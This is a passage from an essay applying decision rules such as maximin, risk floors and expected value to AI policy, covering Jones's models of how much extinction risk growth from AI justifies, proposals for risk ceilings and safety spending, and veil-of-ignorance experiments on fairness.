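The chooser has to decide only whether 20 is acceptable, because any floor above 0 and up to 20 gives the same result as 15, and any floor above 20 and up to 45 gives the same result as 40. Someone who sets the floor at 15 accepts 20, which in the table stands for something like mass death followed by recovery. Few people would consider that tolerable. If the floor is instead the level needed to maintain just institutions, as under Rawls's savings principle, slow development probably meets it only with better safety rules.

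Since no real policy can exclude extinction, practical proposals cap its probability. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested that no company should create more than, for example, a 1 percent existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Such a limit still allows a large total risk, since a company that stayed at 1 percent for 30 months would create a total risk of about 26 percent.

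Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise such a ceiling and also promise that no AI milestone would arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline matters because a rival might otherwise overtake the leading developer. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore requires both promises to hold for every rate of progress that the government cannot rule out.

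In his worked scenario, the most advanced model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed rate, that takes at least 17.2 months, even with all of the developer's computing power on safety. Development may last 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the 30-month limit.

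When research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, one policy that can keep them is to work only on safety for a period and develop afterwards. Because the developer's computing power keeps growing, it can later repeat the full-speed path with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, against 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement and is far above most experts' estimates, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a prediction of the benefit.

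Gan applies worst-case reasoning to one unknown quantity and probabilities to the rest. Koh and Sanguanmoo do something similar in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). Their regulator maximises expected value given its own evidence but prepares for the worst about what AI companies privately know or want. The best policy in their model is a limit on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they admit to "some tension" in maximising expected value over one kind of uncertainty while guarding against the worst in another. The combination is still sensible if the regulator has real evidence about the technology and almost none about what companies know or want, but someone has to decide which unknowns to treat cautiously.

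### What each rule leaves to judgement

The table compares what the rules require. As before, p is the probability that AI proves uncontrollable.

| Rule | Choice among the AI policies | What the chooser must know | What the chooser must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ban | The order of outcomes from worse to better | Which threats are realistic |
| Minimax regret | Slow development | How much better one outcome is than another | Which threats are realistic, and which options to list |
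| Hurwicz's rule | Fast, slow or ban as w rises | Each option's best and worst outcomes, on a numerical scale | The weight w |
| Floor of 15, then expected value | Slow, or the ban if p is above 55% | Which outcomes fall below the floor, and roughly what p is | The floor |
| Floor of 40 | Ban | Which outcomes fall below the floor | The floor |
| Expected value | Fast, slow or ban as p rises | A numerical scale, and roughly what p is | How to estimate p |

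An attraction of maximin was that people whose estimates of p differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree on a policy. Minimax regret preserves this completely, and a floor preserves it for the options it excludes. Both still require judgements about how bad various outcomes are, as Rawls's conditions for using maximin already did. For AI, the most important judgement is whether the worst outcome of slow development is a disaster that humanity could survive.

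### How much risk a cautious person would accept

Economists usually build caution into the utility function and still maximize expected utility. If an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, a gamble with a large prize becomes less attractive. Charles Jones used this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; revised journal version 2024) to calculate how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth from AI. The paper begins with a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone.

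A number γ (gamma) describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. In symbols, with c for consumption and ū for a constant that makes life better than death,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which matches American figures of roughly $250,000 and $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth outweighs the lives at risk. This holds until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, that threshold is 10.

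With γ at 1, a year of life gains value very slowly as people get richer. Consumption has to grow about 55-fold before the value reaches 10 and society stops the AI, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With γ at 2, consumption only has to grow 57 percent, so society runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4 percent risk. With γ at 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should stop once a year of life is worth 5. It is already worth 6, so society should never turn the AI on at any of these values of γ.

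Under the same formula, the answer depends heavily on people's wealth. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a risk of nearly 11 percent, while someone with twice the average would not run it at all. Jones also worries about the opposite mismatch, in which the people building AI tolerate more risk than everyone else. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he says such entrepreneurs "may be more willing to take these gambles".

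Jones's second model calculates the highest one-time risk worth taking to adopt AI permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI either raises growth to 10 percent or immediately makes consumption infinite. It also either leaves the death rate unchanged or halves it, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

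| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption makes little difference once γ is 2 or more, because utility then has an upper limit. With γ at 2, life today has a utility of 6 and infinitely rich life has a utility of 7. Moving from one to the other would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting, which lowers the maximum risk to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent. The tolerated risk keeps falling as γ rises, to about 0.2 percent at a γ of 10. Someone with that γ behaves much like a follower of maximin but would still accept a small enough risk.

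Falls in mortality change the answer because, as Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption is worth less as people get richer, but in this model an extra year of life keeps its value. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the yearly death rate. If the death rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5, the combined rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5, and the expected value of future life rises by a third. That alone justifies a 25 percent risk of extinction (1 − 1.5/2), even if AI makes nobody richer. With that fall in mortality, the tolerated risk is at least 25 percent for any value of γ.

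Someone who is averse to risk with money isn't necessarily averse to extinction risk. When Bostrom assumed that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, his recommended delay grew by less than two years.

Without medical gains, the limit for a γ of 2 is 4.9 percent, close to the 5 percent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. With deaths halved, it is nearly six times as high. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much smaller gains. Even with rapid progress, it expected American life expectancy to rise by only about a fifth by 2100. If AI lengthened lives by a fifth in Jones's model, the limit would be about 13 percent.

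Concern for later generations can raise or lower the tolerated risk. If Jones lowers the discount rate enough, the tolerated risk with infinite consumption and a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. When AI also halves deaths, lowering the discount rate instead raises the tolerated risk from 30 to 91 percent, because later people would live longer too. Part of the increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed and fewer people die. He also gives an example without lasting growth, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it.

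Few people would take that as a reason to accept such a risk. The result depends heavily on the total view of welfare. Jones also points out that his model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. People who think the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk.

### Pauses and spending

Jones's first model assumes that the economy grows only while the AI is running and that the AI can't be made safer. Houlden (2024) relaxes both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an essay that extends the model. If the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, people have less reason to accept the risk of running it, and in one case the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15.

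Houlden then considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improves welfare only if γ is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. Cautious people gain less from a pause because they would run the AI for only a few years anyway, so a slightly lower yearly risk helps them little, and they still lose half a year of growth. The results for the best length of pause changed in August 2025, when Houlden reported an error in the code and found worthwhile pauses that the original version had missed.

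Instead of delaying AI, a government could pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that development will go ahead and asks what people should pay to reduce the danger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person.

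Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending a year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of output in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

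Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These figures exclude people not yet born. When Jones gives weight to future people equal in number to those now alive, the average rises to 18.4 percent. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that even 1 percent would be more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

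These numbers depend on whether safety spending works, and Jones's assumptions about that are guesses. Even so, he reaches a demanding conclusion from a small risk, using only standard values for human life. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes.

Maximin does badly on the same problem. In Jones's model, no amount of money eliminates the risk, so extinction is the worst outcome whatever a government spends. In that outcome, the spending only makes people poorer before they die. Someone following maximin would therefore spend nothing, even if the spending could cut the risk in half.

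### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Harsanyi expected people behind a "veil of ignorance", who do not know their own place in society, to maximise average utility, while Rawls expected them to put the worst off first. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, took this disagreement as a sign that philosophers could not settle the matter by introspection. Each philosopher brings their own interests and experience to the thought experiment, and one person can't easily predict where a discussion among many would end. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore decided to ask groups of real people.

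Groups of participants discussed ways of distributing income and had to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each participant a place in the distribution and paid them accordingly. *Rawls Part III* (2003), a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, reports that all 83 groups agreed. Only one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Ten chose the highest average, and the other 72 chose something in between. The most popular choice was to maximise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum, which is the floor rule applied to people instead of states of the world.

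A more recent study, *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), found stronger support for helping the worst off. Its five online experiments had 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a computer game with three bots, which participants in most of the experiments believed were human. Some positions in the group produced much larger harvests than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who were already doing best. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

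In the first experiment, not knowing raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by a factor of 9.3, though with only 239 participants the plausible range ran from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger experiments with about 890 people each, the factors were 2.6 and 2.2. The factor was 4.5 in a smaller experiment whose participants knew the other players were bots. In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear effect, so the original wording may have drawn attention to fairness.

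The researchers then gave participants new positions and let them choose again, knowing those positions. In the second experiment, 66 percent of those who had originally chosen behind the veil kept the principle of helping the disadvantaged even when it now worked against them, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start.

Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains these choices better than caution does. In the first experiment, references to fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and may have cited fairness to justify their choices. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) uses a laboratory experiment on income to reach a different conclusion. Most participants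 seemed to support redistribution as insurance against their own bad luck, though a sizeable minority did not fit that pattern.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Weidinger's participants had only two principles to choose from, and neither combined a floor with a high average. Some who chose to help the disadvantaged might have preferred such a compromise, as most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups did.

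Experiments on successive generations are further from Rawls's thought experiment. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), people drew on a shared resource that would pass to a later generation, who could do nothing for them in return. Participants who had a 50 percent chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next generation took more care of it, except when the researchers played recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect the noise made the group seem larger and a personal benefit less likely.

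In *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, groups of four made decisions that affected another four people who came to the laboratory about a week later. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* describes an experiment in which participants dividing resources among generations gave a disproportionate amount to the present one. Participants in all of these studies knew which generation they belonged to. Chang's version comes closest to removing that knowledge, since participants had a chance of being their own successors and so had a stake in two generations, but this is a weak substitute for not knowing when one will live.

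### Why the experiments do not settle the argument

The refusal of 82 of 83 groups to maximise the lowest income is weak evidence against Rawls, because the groups faced none of the conditions under which he thought maximin was reasonable. A random draw set their payments, so they could work out their chances. The worst result was a small but tolerable payment, and they had good reason to want more than the minimum. Rawls could have predicted that they would accept some risk. His parties, by contrast, are choosing the basic institutions under which they will spend their whole lives.

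Weidinger's results don't vindicate him either. A preference for helping disadvantaged players in a tree-harvesting game is much weaker than absolute priority for the worst off, and it shrank or disappeared when the wording changed.

A deeper difficulty is that a principle can be popular without being just. If every group had chosen to maximise the average while leaving one member miserable, critics could still object to that principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would answer that impartial agreement is the best available evidence of fairness, since no one is impartial on their own. This answer has some force, because anyone who claims that impartial people would choose a certain principle is making a prediction, and should be able to explain it if real people in roughly the right position keep choosing something else. But people in the laboratory are impartial only about their place in a payment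 scheme. They still know their nationality, their talents and roughly how long they can expect to live.

Participants in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments know that they exist and that the experiment will not end humanity. Most of the groups wanted a floor, and many people might want one for later generations too. To apply a floor to AI, they would have to decide whether mass death followed by recovery would be acceptable for a generation, or whether just institutions must survive. An experiment with a random draw and a few dollars at stake gives them almost no help with that decision, and the people who would have to live with the result cannot take part.
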